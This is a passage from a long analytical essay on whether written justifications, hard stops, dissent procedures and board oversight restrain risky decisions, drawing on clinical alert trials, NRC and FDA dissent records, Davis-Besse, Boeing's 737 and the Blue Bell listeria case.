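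The most discouraging trial of written reasons tested them on opioid prescribing. Kraemer, Althouse and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Different Interventions to Help Primary Care Clinicians Avoid Unsafe Opioid Prescribing*, studied 22,616 patients at 48 practices who had new back pain, headaches or similar complaints and had not taken opioids in the past year. Every practice had an alert that displayed guidelines. Half the practices also required a typed reason, and half, chosen independently, sent clinicians monthly emails comparing them with their peers. Requiring a reason cut the odds of an opioid prescription by an estimated 26%, but the margin of error ran from a 54% cut to an 18% increase. The odds were 40% lower with peer comparison, a statistically significant difference. But the estimate was the same before the first email went out, so those clinicians may have been anticipating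 the emails or may simply have prescribed less from the start.

Two features of the trial could explain the weak result for justification. Clinicians prescribed opioids to only 3.1% of the patients, compared with earlier rates of 15% to 20% at one of the health systems, so there were few prescriptions left to prevent. The health systems had also asked the researchers not to mark missing justifications in the record, so a clinician who left the box empty avoided the embarrassing note that the antibiotic trial would have added.

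Clinicians went ahead in 394 of the 447 cases (88%) where an opioid order triggered the alert. Kraemer and colleagues suspect that most had made up their minds before they started typing a justification. But some clinicians who knew the alert was coming may never have entered the order, and the software doesn't record that. Records of British ministerial directions also leave out decisions dropped before the procedure began.

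Wider reviews tend to favour accountability but don't isolate the effect of the written reason. *Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing*, a review of randomised trials in children, found that accountability and performance feedback reduced inappropriate prescribing more consistently than communication training or stand-alone software. The review doesn't separate accountability from feedback, and feedback may account for most of the effect. The protocol for *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)* describes a planned, more targeted test, which would ask clinicians to justify risky opioid orders only for patients an algorithm has flagged as at elevated risk of overdose. Asking less often might keep clinicians from treating the request as a nuisance.

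### Written reasons against a hard stop

Hospitals have also tried blocking the order. Patients who take warfarin, a blood thinner, together with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. Pharmacists at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania were already phoning clinicians who prescribed both, but some clinicians prescribed both anyway.

Strom and colleagues published a trial in 2010 in which the ordering software blocked the combination. Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe the trial in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*. The researchers randomly assigned 1,971 clinicians, nearly all of them resident physicians, to the block or to the usual phone calls. A blocked clinician who needed the antibiotic urgently had to call the pharmacy. The researchers called the control a "nearly" hard stop because clinicians could override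 it without calling if they stated that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. Clinicians used this exception for only seven alerts.

The block made clinicians less likely to reorder the drug. They did not reorder it within ten minutes in 57% of 194 alerts, compared with 13.5% of the 148 control-group cases that would have triggered the alert. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined steadily, but some of it remained at the end.

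The block also delayed treatment that patients needed. One patient got the antibiotic three days late, and a critically ill patient who needed it to prevent infection never got it. Two others got warfarin late, one by a day and the other by three. The university's ethics board stopped the trial after about six months. At the start, the board had been so sure the block would help that it questioned whether withholding it from the control group was ethical.

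Strom and Schinnar found no infection or clot that the delays had caused. They also didn't know how many episodes of bleeding the block had prevented, so it may have done more good than harm. The board had to compare four identifiable patients with an unknown number who avoided bleeding because of the block. Anyone running a hard stop will face the same problem, because it will always be easier to count the people delayed than the harms prevented.

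The Cleveland Clinic had a better experience with blocking duplicate laboratory tests. A doctor who wants to repeat a blocked test has to telephone the laboratory's client services. Procop et al. (2014) reported that this hard stop had prevented 11,790 duplicate orders in two years, with no reports of harm. The clinic also uses a softer alert that doctors can dismiss. Cleveland Clinic's *Laboratory Stewardship* reports that in 2022 the hard stops were 99% effective and the soft ones about 15%, with doctors dismissing a growing share of the soft ones over time. A warning can't change doctors' estimate of the danger if they don't read it. Procop told Physician's Weekly that many doctors weren't reading the hard stop's message, and tried several times to get past it before realising that they couldn't.

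| Study | What the clinician faced | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeker and colleagues | Typed reason, visible in the record | Training only | Inappropriate antibiotics at 6.1% of visits against 14.2% |
| Persell and colleagues | Warning, peer norm and typed reason | Training only | 8.7 fewer men given a PSA test per 100 |
| Kraemer and colleagues | Guideline and typed reason; blanks not marked | Guideline only | No significant effect on opioid prescriptions |
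| Strom and Schinnar | Order blocked, with a call to the pharmacy | Phone call from a pharmacist | 57% of orders dropped against 13.5%; four patients treated late or not at all |
| Cleveland Clinic | Order blocked, with a call to client services | Alert that doctors can dismiss | 99% effective against about 15% |

None of these studies compared a required written reason with a hard stop for the same order, and their percentages measure different things, so the comparison is indirect. Still, the hard stops changed far more of the orders that triggered them, even when the clinician hadn't read the message. The harm a hard stop can do depends on what it delays. A repeat blood test or a rocket launch can usually wait, but an antibiotic for a critically ill patient often can't. Strom's trial is therefore a weaker argument against a hard stop on rocket launches than it first appears, although it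 would be a stronger one if the delayed product prevented deaths.

### When accountability improves judgement

Laboratory research helps explain why asking for reasons works in some settings and fails in others. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed experiments in which people expected to justify their judgements to someone else. They concluded that this expectation can reduce biases, have no effect on them or make them worse, depending on the conditions under which people must justify themselves.

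Having to justify a choice improves thinking under quite demanding conditions. People think more carefully and self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be well informed, interested in accuracy and entitled to ask for an explanation. People in this position have to prepare for objections from any direction, and may discover a good one. When they know what the audience wants to hear, they tend to move towards it, which takes less effort. If they learn only after committing to a choice that they must explain it, they concentrate on defending it and can become more attached to it.

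By these standards, Thiokol's fax on the night before the Challenger launch was close to a worst case. The company's managers had already decided and knew what their customer wanted, so in writing it they were more likely to collect reasons for launching than to test them.

The medical trials are also harder to interpret because the alert appears after the clinician has entered the order. This timing should encourage self-justification, which may partly explain why 88% of the opioid orders went through. But a clinician who has seen the alert a few times can anticipate it when choosing what to order. An executive who fills in an override form once in a career gets no such practice. A company could make up for this by asking for the manager's reasons early, for instance before the result of the safety review comes out.

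It also matters whether a superior will judge a manager on the result (outcome accountability) or on whether the manager weighed the evidence properly, regardless of the result (process accountability). Lerner and Tetlock found that process accountability generally led to better thinking, while outcome accountability could deepen people's commitment to a failing course of action. This makes sense, because a manager who will be condemned for a failed project anyway has little to lose by gambling on its recovery.

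When disasters are rare, outcomes are an especially poor guide to the quality of a decision. Suppose one manager launches at a 1% risk of disaster and another at 3%. A superior who looks only at results will nearly always praise both and have almost no way to tell that one took three times the risk. Asking to see the managers' analyses would at least give the superior something to compare.

Process accountability has its own weakness, because people can follow the steps without thinking. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, a chapter on how organisations choose between the two, reviews the experiments that favour process and notes blind spots in that research. A laboratory volunteer has far less time than Power's accountants, who had whole careers, to learn how to use a tidy form to satisfy whoever reads it.

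Experiments with working professionals give another reason for caution. In *Do the Right Thing*, account managers, researchers and creative staff from advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. The effects of accountability differed considerably from those in ordinary laboratory studies. Managers did not always emphasise the most accurate information, and sometimes preferred what was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to. For an executive, those people may include investors who are waiting for the launch, and having to write a justification for them could make the executive more likely to override a safety objection.

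### Near misses and the need to explain them

Judging by outcomes also affects how people interpret near misses. Dillon and Tinsley (*How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, 2008) asked participants to assess the manager of a space mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version of the story, but the mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager much as they rated the successful one. In a second task, they decided whether to drive a planetary rover when a storm threatened. Those who knew that earlier drives in similar weather had ended safely were more willing to take the risk. Participants had no launch schedule to meet, but they showed the same pattern that Vaughan found in the history of the O-rings.

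*How to Avoid Catastrophe* (Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen, 2011) reports that, in a later version of the experiment, participants who expected to explain their ratings to upper management judged the lucky manager as harshly as the one whose mission had failed. Having to explain themselves apparently led them to discount the good outcome. If the same thing happens in real organisations, requiring a written reason might be most useful after a flight with a damaged seal or lost foam, well before anyone has to decide on a disputed launch.

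But the participants were judging someone else's decision and lost nothing by being severe, whereas Mulloy judged his own project each time he waived the launch constraint.

### Earnings targets and workplace injuries

None of these experiments put much money at stake, so they don't show how strongly commercial pressure pulls the other way. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) offers a rough measure. Caskey and Ozel matched companies' earnings with injury records that a US safety agency had collected from individual shops and factories between 2002 and 2011. Managers dislike falling just short of the earnings forecasts that stock analysts publish, so when a company exactly meets or barely beats its forecast, its managers may well have strained to do so.

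Injury rates were significantly higher at those companies than at companies that missed the forecast or beat it comfortably. About one worker in 24 was injured, compared with about one in 27 elsewhere, according to OHS Insider, a trade publication. That is a relative increase of about 12%. The higher rates were associated with heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending, which includes safety training and maintenance.

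This is a correlation, and companies that barely meet forecasts may differ from others in ways the data don't capture. But the mechanism is plausible, and it doesn't require anyone to override a safety objection. A manager can ask for more overtime or postpone some training without any single decision looking dangerous enough to require a form. A written escalation procedure would miss most of these decisions, because it covers only choices that somebody has recognised as a safety question.

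Attention from investors can also help. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found lower injury rates at companies that more analysts followed. These companies were also more likely to put safety clauses in the chief executive's contract. Analysts' forecasts tempt managers to cut corners, but analysts may also make it harder to hide the results. The two findings are compatible because how closely outsiders watch a company is different from how near it is to missing a target.

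### From prescriptions to launch decisions

Doctors who prescribe an unnecessary antibiotic gain little, perhaps a satisfied patient and a shorter conversation. *G* in the model is therefore small, and a slightly embarrassing line in a medical record can be enough to change the decision. An executive who expects a delay to cost hundreds of millions would need a much stronger deterrent, so the antibiotic trial can't show whether requiring a signature would change decisions under that kind of pressure. Caskey and Ozel's results suggest that even the ordinary wish to meet a forecast has measurable effects on safety.

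I think an even more important difference is that the clinicians in these trials faced a question whose answer their profession had already agreed on.

A doctor who wants to give antibiotics for a cold will struggle to write a reason that a colleague would accept, but a manager who wants to launch a new machine will have much less trouble because the specialists may disagree.

Having to write a justification may affect executives more than doctors. Doctors see so many alerts that they stop reading them, and both Strom's block and the Cleveland Clinic's soft alerts became less effective over time. An executive who rarely overrides a safety review won't get used to the form, and may worry much more about an inquiry than a doctor does about a note in a patient's file. Executives can get used to it too, however, once their organisation starts to issue waivers for every flight.

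The results for hard stops probably carry over better, since a block doesn't depend on the manager's conscience or fear of blame. But doctors tried to get around a block on blood tests even though they stood to gain almost nothing from the tests. Executives with a lot to gain would have reason to pressure or replace whoever can release the block. No trial has tested a hard stop on people with that kind of power.

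A direct test on launch decisions is hardly feasible. Suppose managers override half of all serious objections without a written procedure and a quarter with one. Researchers would need nearly 60 disputed launches with the procedure and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting even that large an effect. They would also need an organisation willing to decide at random which launches use the procedure.

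## How often formal dissent succeeds at nuclear and drug regulators

Nobody is likely to run that trial, but two American regulators have recorded enough disagreements to make counting them worthwhile. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides how companies may operate reactors, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines they may sell. The regulators' managers don't lose money, as the companies do, while a reactor stands idle or a drug waits for approval. *G* in the earlier inequality is therefore smaller for them, but some of the commercial pressure still reaches them. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of earlier research, cites a study of FDA decisions after a 1992 law introduced deadlines. Approvals clustered just before the deadlines, and the study linked these late approvals to more safety problems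 once the drugs were on sale.

### Objecting before and after a decision

The NRC has separate procedures for objecting to a draft and to a settled decision. The non-concurrence process, which dates from 2006, covers drafts, and only employees with an official part in writing or reviewing the document may use it. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Non-Concurrence Process* (2010) sets out the steps. The objector describes the problem on a form, and a supervisor adds comments. The manager responsible for the document then records what the agency has done about the objection. Finally, the official due to sign the document signs it or sends it back.

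The form accompanies the document, so the official who signs it can see that somebody objects, but can go ahead without anyone else's agreement. Harrison (2018) noted in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, an internal NRC report, that the rules even let the official sign before anyone had finished evaluating the objection if there was a "compelling reason".

Any NRC employee or contractor may file a differing professional opinion to challenge a decision the agency has already made. A panel of at least three people reviews it. The panelists come from outside the chains of command involved if possible, and one is supposed to come from a list the objector provides. The panel reports to a senior manager, who decides. An employee who loses can appeal to the NRC's top career official. Unlike NASA's formal dissent procedure, this one allows an objector to stay anonymous by working through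 a colleague, according to POGO.

Troy Pruett, who oversaw the NRC's inspectors at the Palo Verde nuclear plant and other plants in the region, filed differing professional opinions against two decisions that let a Palo Verde reactor keep running with one of its two emergency diesel generators out of action. The generator had exploded during a test. The plant's licence let the reactor run for up to 10 days with one generator, but the repair would take much longer, so the owner asked for 21 days and then for 62, and the NRC agreed both times.

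*NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum 2017), an article for the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, reviews the panel's report, which made 18 observations, many of them damaging to the NRC. The agency's own guidance said that staff should not review a request to run for more than 14 days with a generator unavailable. The owner's risk calculation assumed that no other safety equipment would fail or be out of service in the meantime. The NRC had also refused another plant's 65-day request, which the panel could not distinguish from this one. Most of the panel still concluded that the approvals were right.

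Lochbaum found this baffling. The panel may have thought the NRC's decision was sound even though it was reached carelessly, since breaking a procedure doesn't by itself make a reactor dangerous. In a simple tally, the case would count as a defeat for Pruett, but the panel also recommended new guidance on long equipment outages, which were part of his complaint.

The procedure was also too slow to affect the decision. POGO found that most differing professional opinions between 2005 and 2013 took 200 to 300 days, several times longer than the 62 days at issue, so even a successful objector could expect to influence only the next request.

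In March 2026 the NRC introduced much shorter targets for resolving staff objections. *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the agency now aims to resolve non-concurrences in 11 to 15 business days, compared with 59 in the past, and differing professional opinions in 11 to 21, compared with an earlier target of 135. Staff first rank each objection by safety significance and spend less time on minor ones. Mike King, the NRC's executive director for operations, said many of the disputes had not been very significant for safety.

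Faster rulings would help objectors in cases like Palo Verde. The initial ranking worries me more, because an objection's importance may not be clear until someone has investigated it, as with the foam that hit Columbia. In 2018, Harrison found that the people who filed objections worried mainly about whether the procedures worked, while the managers who decided the cases worried mainly about how long the procedures took.

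### How many objections changed a decision

The most useful count comes from 2002, when a panel made up mostly of senior managers reviewed all 47 objections filed since 1994 under an earlier version of the differing professional opinion procedure. The panel was looking for employees who deserved recognition (NRC, 2002). It found 13 objections significant enough to merit it, and six of the employees who filed them had already been recognized. The panel recommended awards for two others because their objections had led to "changed and improved regulatory decisions", and letters of commendation for the remaining five.

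So at least two of the 47 objections (4%) changed a decision, and the managers valued the contribution of 13 (28%). The number that changed a decision could be anywhere from two to 13, or higher if the panel considered some of the changes too minor to reward.

The NRC (2014) reported 28 differing professional opinions since 2004 and 24 decisions on them, but did not say how many decisions went the objector's way. Of the 12 objectors who still worked at the agency, nine answered its survey, and seven of those said the process had added value to the final decision. Objectors who had left, perhaps because of how the agency treated them, were not surveyed.

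The inspector general's auditors could not establish how many non-concurrences had been filed. They found 20 forms from March 2007 to March 2010, only seven of them filed under the required template, and thought there might be more. POGO puts the average from 2010 to 2018 at almost 15 non-concurrences and a little over three differing professional opinions a year. King's more recent figure for both together is about 10 a year or fewer, out of thousands of decisions.

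No reliable success rate exists for either procedure, and the NRC may not consider such a rate important. Harrison found that interviewees widely agreed the agency would keep both procedures even if they never changed a decision, because it valued giving staff a formal way to be heard and answered.

POGO found few public success stories at any of the six agencies it examined. In one, at the NRC in 2019, an employee objected to the handling of a reactor fuel issue, lost, then appealed and got the agency to clarify its policies. The usual reply is that most successes happen quietly, before anyone files anything. Harrison's interviewees agreed and added that the number of disputes settled this way is "not measurable". They also said that filings can rise or fall for good or bad reasons.

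I find the reply plausible, but it could explain almost any number of filings. It is more convincing at an agency where people feel safe speaking up.

### What happens to the people who object

The NRC has repeatedly asked its staff about its dissent procedures, and people who have used them give more negative answers than staff in general. In the 2014 account, only 15% of all employees said they would be unwilling to file a differing professional opinion, but 18% thought filing one could affect their careers and another 46% weren't sure.

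Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) reports on a 2013 survey of people who had filed non-concurrences. Three quarters reported poor performance reviews afterwards, 63% felt excluded from work activities, and 25% thought they had missed promotions because they filed. Only 32% said managers had fully considered their views before deciding. In a 2016 survey of people who had filed differing professional opinions, every respondent reported some negative consequence. According to Utility Dive, an energy news site, they felt excluded from work and passed over for advancement.

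These are small groups describing what they believe happened, and someone who has just lost an argument may see a bad review as punishment. The inspector general's auditors tried to check for retaliation by comparing objectors' appraisals from before and after they filed. Three objectors received lower scores immediately after filing, but nothing in the appraisals linked the scores to the objections. A manager who was retaliating would be unlikely to write that down, so the comparison can't show whether retaliation occurred.

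The NRC also rewards some objectors. Six of the nine who answered its earlier survey had received awards, and all nine said management had heard their views. But an agency can treat an objection fairly and still let colleagues be unpleasant to the objector. According to POGO, Pruett wrote after the ruling on his Palo Verde case that senior executives had described differing professional opinions as "nuclear bombs". If people at Pruett's level hear that, more junior staff will probably hesitate to file.

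### Davis-Besse and the missing reasons

In its most notorious decision of this period, the NRC did not follow its own rule that staff must document important decisions.

In 2001, after the operator of one nuclear plant found cracks in the tubes that pass through the lid of its reactor vessel, the NRC asked the operators of similar reactors to inspect theirs by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. Inspecting the tubes meant shutting down the reactor. FirstEnergy, the owner of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait until the end of March 2002, when it already planned to shut down for refuelling. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, describes what the NRC did next.

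In mid-September the NRC's staff concluded that Davis-Besse would fail four of five safety principles if it kept running past December without an inspection. They later decided it probably failed the fifth too. All six of the other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked nozzles and leaks. But the NRC believed it needed more direct proof of a leak at Davis-Besse to order a shutdown on that ground, and only a shutdown could provide that proof. The staff instead drafted a shutdown order on the ground that a hazardous condition might exist.

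At the end of November, the NRC told FirstEnergy that the order had gone to the commissioners, and asked whether the company could do anything to make it unnecessary. The next day FirstEnergy offered to shut down the reactor by 16 February, run it slightly cooler until then, and assign a dedicated operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle failed. One NRC official regarded the measures as "window dressing". Staff did think the dedicated operator would reduce the risk significantly, but after agreeing to the offer, the NRC learned that the operator would also have other duties.

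Managers asked the staff whether they were worried about running the reactor until February. Some were, but none said a nozzle was likely to shoot out of the lid. The NRC accepted the offer within days and dropped the order. This was a softer override than Thiokol's because the specialists had doubts but did not insist on a shutdown when asked.

The plant stopped in February 2002, and in March workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole the size of a pineapple through the lid's six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining, which had begun to bulge, was holding back the reactor's cooling water. The acid had probably been corroding the steel for several years, so a December shutdown would not have prevented the damage, but it would have spared the public about seven weeks of the reactor running in that condition.

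The NRC estimated the added risk of core damage at about 1 in 18,500 a year, which exceeded the level it generally accepted even though the estimate left out corrosion. GAO's consultants thought the true risk was higher.

GAO could not judge whether the decision had been reasonable because the NRC had not recorded its deliberations, and there were no notes of the meeting where it decided. The agency had promised FirstEnergy a written assessment in the near future but delivered it a year later, in December 2002, with a four-page evaluation that did not fully explain how the plant had met the safety principles. The hole was widely known by then, and Lerner and Tetlock's evidence suggests that an explanation this late was likely to be mostly a defence of the decision.

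The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had made the decision largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The NRC denied this, and GAO found nothing in the files to support or refute the denial. In its response to a draft of GAO's report, the NRC complained that the draft was not balanced (NRC 2004). It also rejected a recommendation to write specific guidance on when to shut a plant down.

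A documentation rule can't restrain managers who can ignore it and still carry out their decision. If FirstEnergy had needed the NRC's written assessment to keep running the plant past December, the NRC would have had to explain beforehand how the plant met five principles that the staff thought it failed.

### Disagreements over new drugs

FDA reviewers can put their disagreement on record without filing an objection. Specialists in medicine, statistics and other fields each write a review of a proposed drug, and the agency must publish these reviews within about a month of approving it. *Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration* (MacGregor, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) searched the files of all 174 new drugs approved from 2011 to 2015 and found at least one disagreement in 42 of them (24%). Most were about matters such as safety warnings or follow-up studies, but for 12 drugs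 (7% of the 174) people disagreed about whether to approve the drug.

The FDA approved every drug in the sample, so whoever opposed approval lost. The opponents were mostly specialists and the people coordinating their reviews.

| Role | Disputes over approval | Times this side opposed approval |
|---|---|---|
| Medical reviewers | 6 | 5 |
| Statisticians | 4 | 3 |
| Team leaders across disciplines | 8 | 4 |
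| Division directors | 9 | 1 |
| Office directors | 5 | 0 |

The files cover only approved drugs, so they don't establish that senior officials nearly always override their reviewers. They leave out objections that persuaded the FDA to reject a drug, and cases where a director blocked a drug that the reviewers liked. With 12 disputed approvals, objectors would have succeeded 20% of the time if there were 15 objections in all, and 92% of the time if there were 150.

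Objectors may also have won concessions in the cases they lost. The FDA required a follow-up study or a risk-management plan for 11 of the 12 disputed approvals. However, MacGregor and colleagues did not compare this with how often undisputed approvals carried the same conditions, so the requirements may not have been a response to the objections.

The FDA's drug centre, which has more than 5,000 employees, also has a formal dissent procedure. Staff can take an objection up through their managers to the centre's director and then to a panel, but the director still makes the final decision. POGO learned in 2020 that the official who runs the panels had received two submissions in nine years and rejected both because they did not meet the criteria. Over much of the same period, MacGregor and colleagues found 12 disputes about approval by reading the files, so the number of formal dissents understated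 how often the centre's scientists disagreed.

*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* covers 2010 to 2021 and finds that the FDA went against its outside advisory committees on 25 of 207 votes (12%) about whether to approve a new drug. In 20 of those cases, the agency approved a drug after an unfavourable vote. By contrast, the review of earlier research found that the FDA was usually more cautious than its advisers when it departed from their advice. Some committees had voted to wait for more trial results, so part of the difference may come from later approvals, which hardly count as overrides if they followed new evidence.

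These counts do not show who was right. The FDA approved aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, after its statistical and clinical reviews reached very different conclusions. *Avoiding future controversies in the Alzheimer’s disease space* argues that the statistical review, which many people saw as a warning that managers should have heeded, contained several important errors. According to the paper, the clinical review was sounder overall but played down an inconvenient trial. Even with a perfect record of who prevailed, researchers would have to compare those decisions with what later happened to patients, which MacGregor and colleagues did not attempt.

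Disagreements within the FDA may become harder for outsiders to see. By 2020 the agency was moving towards publishing one integrated review for each drug instead of separate reviews, and MacGregor and colleagues questioned whether disagreements would still appear in it.

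## Whether escalation to the board helps: Boeing, Blue Bell and OceanGate

Objectors at the NRC and the FDA ultimately appeal to a senior official of the same agency. In a company, the board of directors is above the chief executive and can overrule or replace them, or hire investigators who answer only to the board. The chief executive's subordinates can't do any of this, so an objection that has failed with every manager might still succeed with the board.

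But, as Schuett pointed out, part-time directors depend on managers for their information. If the managers leave an objection out, the directors will probably hear of it only if the objector writes to them or a rule requires someone to report it. At Boeing, a former manager wrote to the board. At the ice-cream maker Blue Bell, no rule required managers to report contamination to the board, and they didn't report it for more than a year.

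### Ed Pierson's warnings about the 737

Ed Pierson was a senior manager at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, which built all of the company's 737s. In June 2018 Boeing raised its target there from 47 to 52 planes a month and planned to go to 57 in 2019, although late parts had already put the factory far behind. Pierson (2019), in *Statement of Edward F. Pierson*, told a congressional committee that more than ten times the normal number of jobs were behind schedule, planned overtime had more than doubled, and quality problems had risen by over 30%. He feared that tired people doing work out of order would miss inspections and build hazards into the planes.

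On 9 June he bypassed several superiors and emailed Scott Campbell, general manager of the 737 programme. He recommended shutting down the production line until workers could finish the planes safely, and wrote that he hesitated to put his own family on a Boeing plane. Campbell answered that safety and quality came before schedule, but said nothing about a shutdown.

They met on 18 July and Pierson asked again. "We can't do that. I can't do that," Campbell told him. Pierson said he had seen the military stop operations over less, and Campbell replied that "the military isn't a profit-making organization". But he promised an analysis of whether conditions in the factory had created risks that customers should know about. Pierson recorded the promise in an email the next day and retired two weeks later. As far as he knows, Boeing never acted on his recommendations.

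If Campbell meant literally that he couldn't stop the line, the decision belonged to someone above him. A written escalation procedure would have required him to send Pierson's recommendation to that person. Without one, he could reject it himself, and Pierson's only record of it was an email.

On 29 October, Lion Air Flight 610, a 737 MAX built at Renton that summer, crashed in Indonesia, killing all 189 people aboard. Pierson, who had retired by then, began raising his concerns again.

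| Date | Recipient | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| June and July 2018 | Scott Campbell, general manager | Safety comes first, but the line can't stop |
| 19 December 2018 | Dennis Muilenburg, chairman and chief executive | Passed the letter to Boeing's general counsel |
| January and February 2019 | Michael Luttig, general counsel, and an assistant | Boeing's data gave no sign of "embedded quality or safety issues" |
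| 19 February 2019 | Board of directors | No reply before the next crash |

Luttig, a retired judge, spoke to Pierson three times and asked what he would do to investigate. Pierson proposed that a team of specialists with no stake in the programme examine the production data and interview workers. The lawyers relied on the data Boeing already had. This was weak reassurance, because one of Pierson's complaints was that rushed workers skipped inspections and left paperwork incomplete, so the data could be missing defects. Muilenburg had also handed a safety question to the company's chief lawyer, who would naturally be thinking about lawsuits after a fatal crash, which Power would call managing the secondary risk.

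Nineteen days after Pierson wrote to the board, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, another new 737 MAX, crashed and killed 157 people. Part-time directors couldn't have investigated a factory in that time, but they could have asked Muilenburg, who was also their chairman, what he had done about the first letter. Pierson wrote to the board again on 12 March, this time to say that he was going to the regulators.

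Heeding Pierson might not have prevented either crash. In both, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a sensor gave it false readings. Boeing replied that no investigating authority had found that factory conditions contributed (Engineering News, *Retired Boeing manager will testify on 737 Max production fears*). It also called the suggested link "completely unfounded" (KIRO 7). Indonesia's final report did not list factory conditions among the many causes it identified. Pierson suspected that the factory was connected to the sensor problems, but by his own account someone had removed a defective sensor from the Lion Air plane before its last flight. If the board had accepted everything in his letter, it would have stopped the production line, but it might well have left the software unchanged and the existing planes in service.

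The episode is therefore better evidence of what happens to an objection on its way to a board than of what a board can prevent. Pierson put his warning in writing at every level, and it reached the board eight months after he first sent it. Each recipient could let production continue by doing nothing.

### What Blue Bell's directors heard

Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas company, made almost nothing but ice cream. In 2015 the bacterium listeria contaminated its products, and eight people fell ill, three of whom died. The company recalled all its products, shut its plants and laid off more than a third of its workers. A stockholder obtained the board's minutes and sued the directors and two executives on the company's behalf.

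Blue Bell's board minutes let outsiders compare what managers knew with what they told the board, which is rarely possible. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019), the Delaware Supreme Court decision that allowed the suit to proceed, sets out the comparison. The court had to draw every fair inference in the stockholder's favour at that stage, so these are allegations that no trial had tested, though many rest on the company's own documents.

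Inspectors had been finding leaks, dirt and disrepair at Blue Bell's plants since 2009. The company had five positive tests for listeria in 2013 and ten more in 2014. In January 2014 an outside laboratory twice reported likely listeria at the Oklahoma plant, the second time five days before a board meeting. There is nothing about it in the minutes of that meeting. In April, when there were more positive tests, the vice president of operations told the directors about a good report from the Texas environmental regulator. In September he told them that an outside sanitation audit had gone well.

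That remark about the audit was the only discussion of food safety in the minutes until the recalls began. The board met again on 19 February 2015, six days after Texas health officials notified the company of listeria in its samples, and still heard nothing about it. The directors first discussed the problem on 25 February, two days after a limited recall, and left the response to management. A month later, when health authorities were already linking infections in Kansas to the Texas plant, the directors passed a resolution supporting the chief executive and his staff. The full recall came on 20 April.

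So the directors heard only the favourable part of the safety information. This may be worse than hearing nothing, since a director who hears of one good audit and no bad tests will reasonably lower their estimate of *p*. The managers may not have planned this, since people like to bring good news to a meeting and no rule required them to bring the rest. On the night before the Challenger launch, Mulloy and Reinartz likewise passed on the concern that had a written trigger but not the one about the O-rings.

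### A duty to try

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its courts' rulings on directors' duties matter well beyond the state. Under a 1996 decision known as *Caremark*, directors breach their duty of loyalty if they make no attempt to set up a system for reporting problems to them, or if they have one and consciously fail to monitor it. Either failure counts as bad faith. Judges have called a claim of this kind possibly the hardest in corporate law to win.

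The lower court had dismissed the Blue Bell suit. In its view, the company had monitoring in place, and the stockholder was complaining that the monitoring worked badly, which is not a breach. Blue Bell had a sanitation manual, outside auditors and regular visits from government inspectors, and its managers reported to the board on operations.

Strine, the chief justice, answered that all this showed managers following the rules that applied to them, but did not show that the board had done anything. Managers probably mention some operational matter at every company's board meetings, so if that were enough, no board could fail the test. Blue Bell's directors had no food safety committee, no regular time set aside to discuss food safety, and no rule requiring managers to send them important safety reports. Because food was the company's only real product, the court called safety "mission critical"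 and held that directors must at least "try" to set up a reasonable system for hearing about it.

The duty goes no further than that. The court said expressly that it was not examining how well a reporting system worked, and it cited earlier suits that had failed for this reason. In one, a bank had paid $50 million because its employees failed to comply with a law on reporting suspicious transactions, but its board had put procedures in place. In another, General Motors' customers had died, but the company had a system for reporting risks to its board, and the stockholders argued that it should have had a better one.

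Suppose Blue Bell's directors had set up a committee, read every listeria result and decided in good faith that the plants could keep running while staff cleaned them. The same three people might have died, but the directors would have been much harder to sue. In the earlier model, the law raises *L* for directors who make no effort to find out, but raises it little for those who find out and decide badly. I think that is defensible, because judges looking back after a disaster tend to find any decision that preceded it reckless. But it means that complying with *Marchand* only requires a company to arrange for its directors to be informed.

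### The case against Boeing's board

New York State's pension fund and a Colorado fund for firefighters and police sued Boeing's directors under the same duty. In September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn, a judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery, refused to dismiss the claim. Like Strine, Zurn was ruling on allegations. The funds alleged failings much like those alleged at Blue Bell: Boeing's board had no committee directly responsible for aircraft safety, did not regularly discuss safety and did not require managers to report on it. Zurn also held that the Lion Air crash was a warning the directors should have heeded, so the claim also rested on the other half of the *Caremark* test.

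CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) reminded directors to oversee critical safety risks, and added that for litigation it was perhaps even more important to document that work in a form they could give to stockholders. This advice illustrates the ritual view well. It could also help, because a board that wants minutes of a safety discussion has to hold one, and somebody may then ask an awkward question.

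The parties settled for $237.5 million in November 2021, and Zurn approved the terms the following February. According to the Fire and Police Pension Association of Colorado's *Statements on Proposed Settlement of Boeing Lawsuit* (2021), it would be the largest sum ever recovered in a Delaware suit of this kind. The directors were fully insured, and the agreement had their insurers pay the whole amount to Boeing, according to ISS's *Investors Await Boeing 737 MAX Settlement*. Fox Business' *Boeing shareholders reach settlement in 737 MAX board oversight suit* reported that people familiar with the talks expected no admission of wrongdoing.

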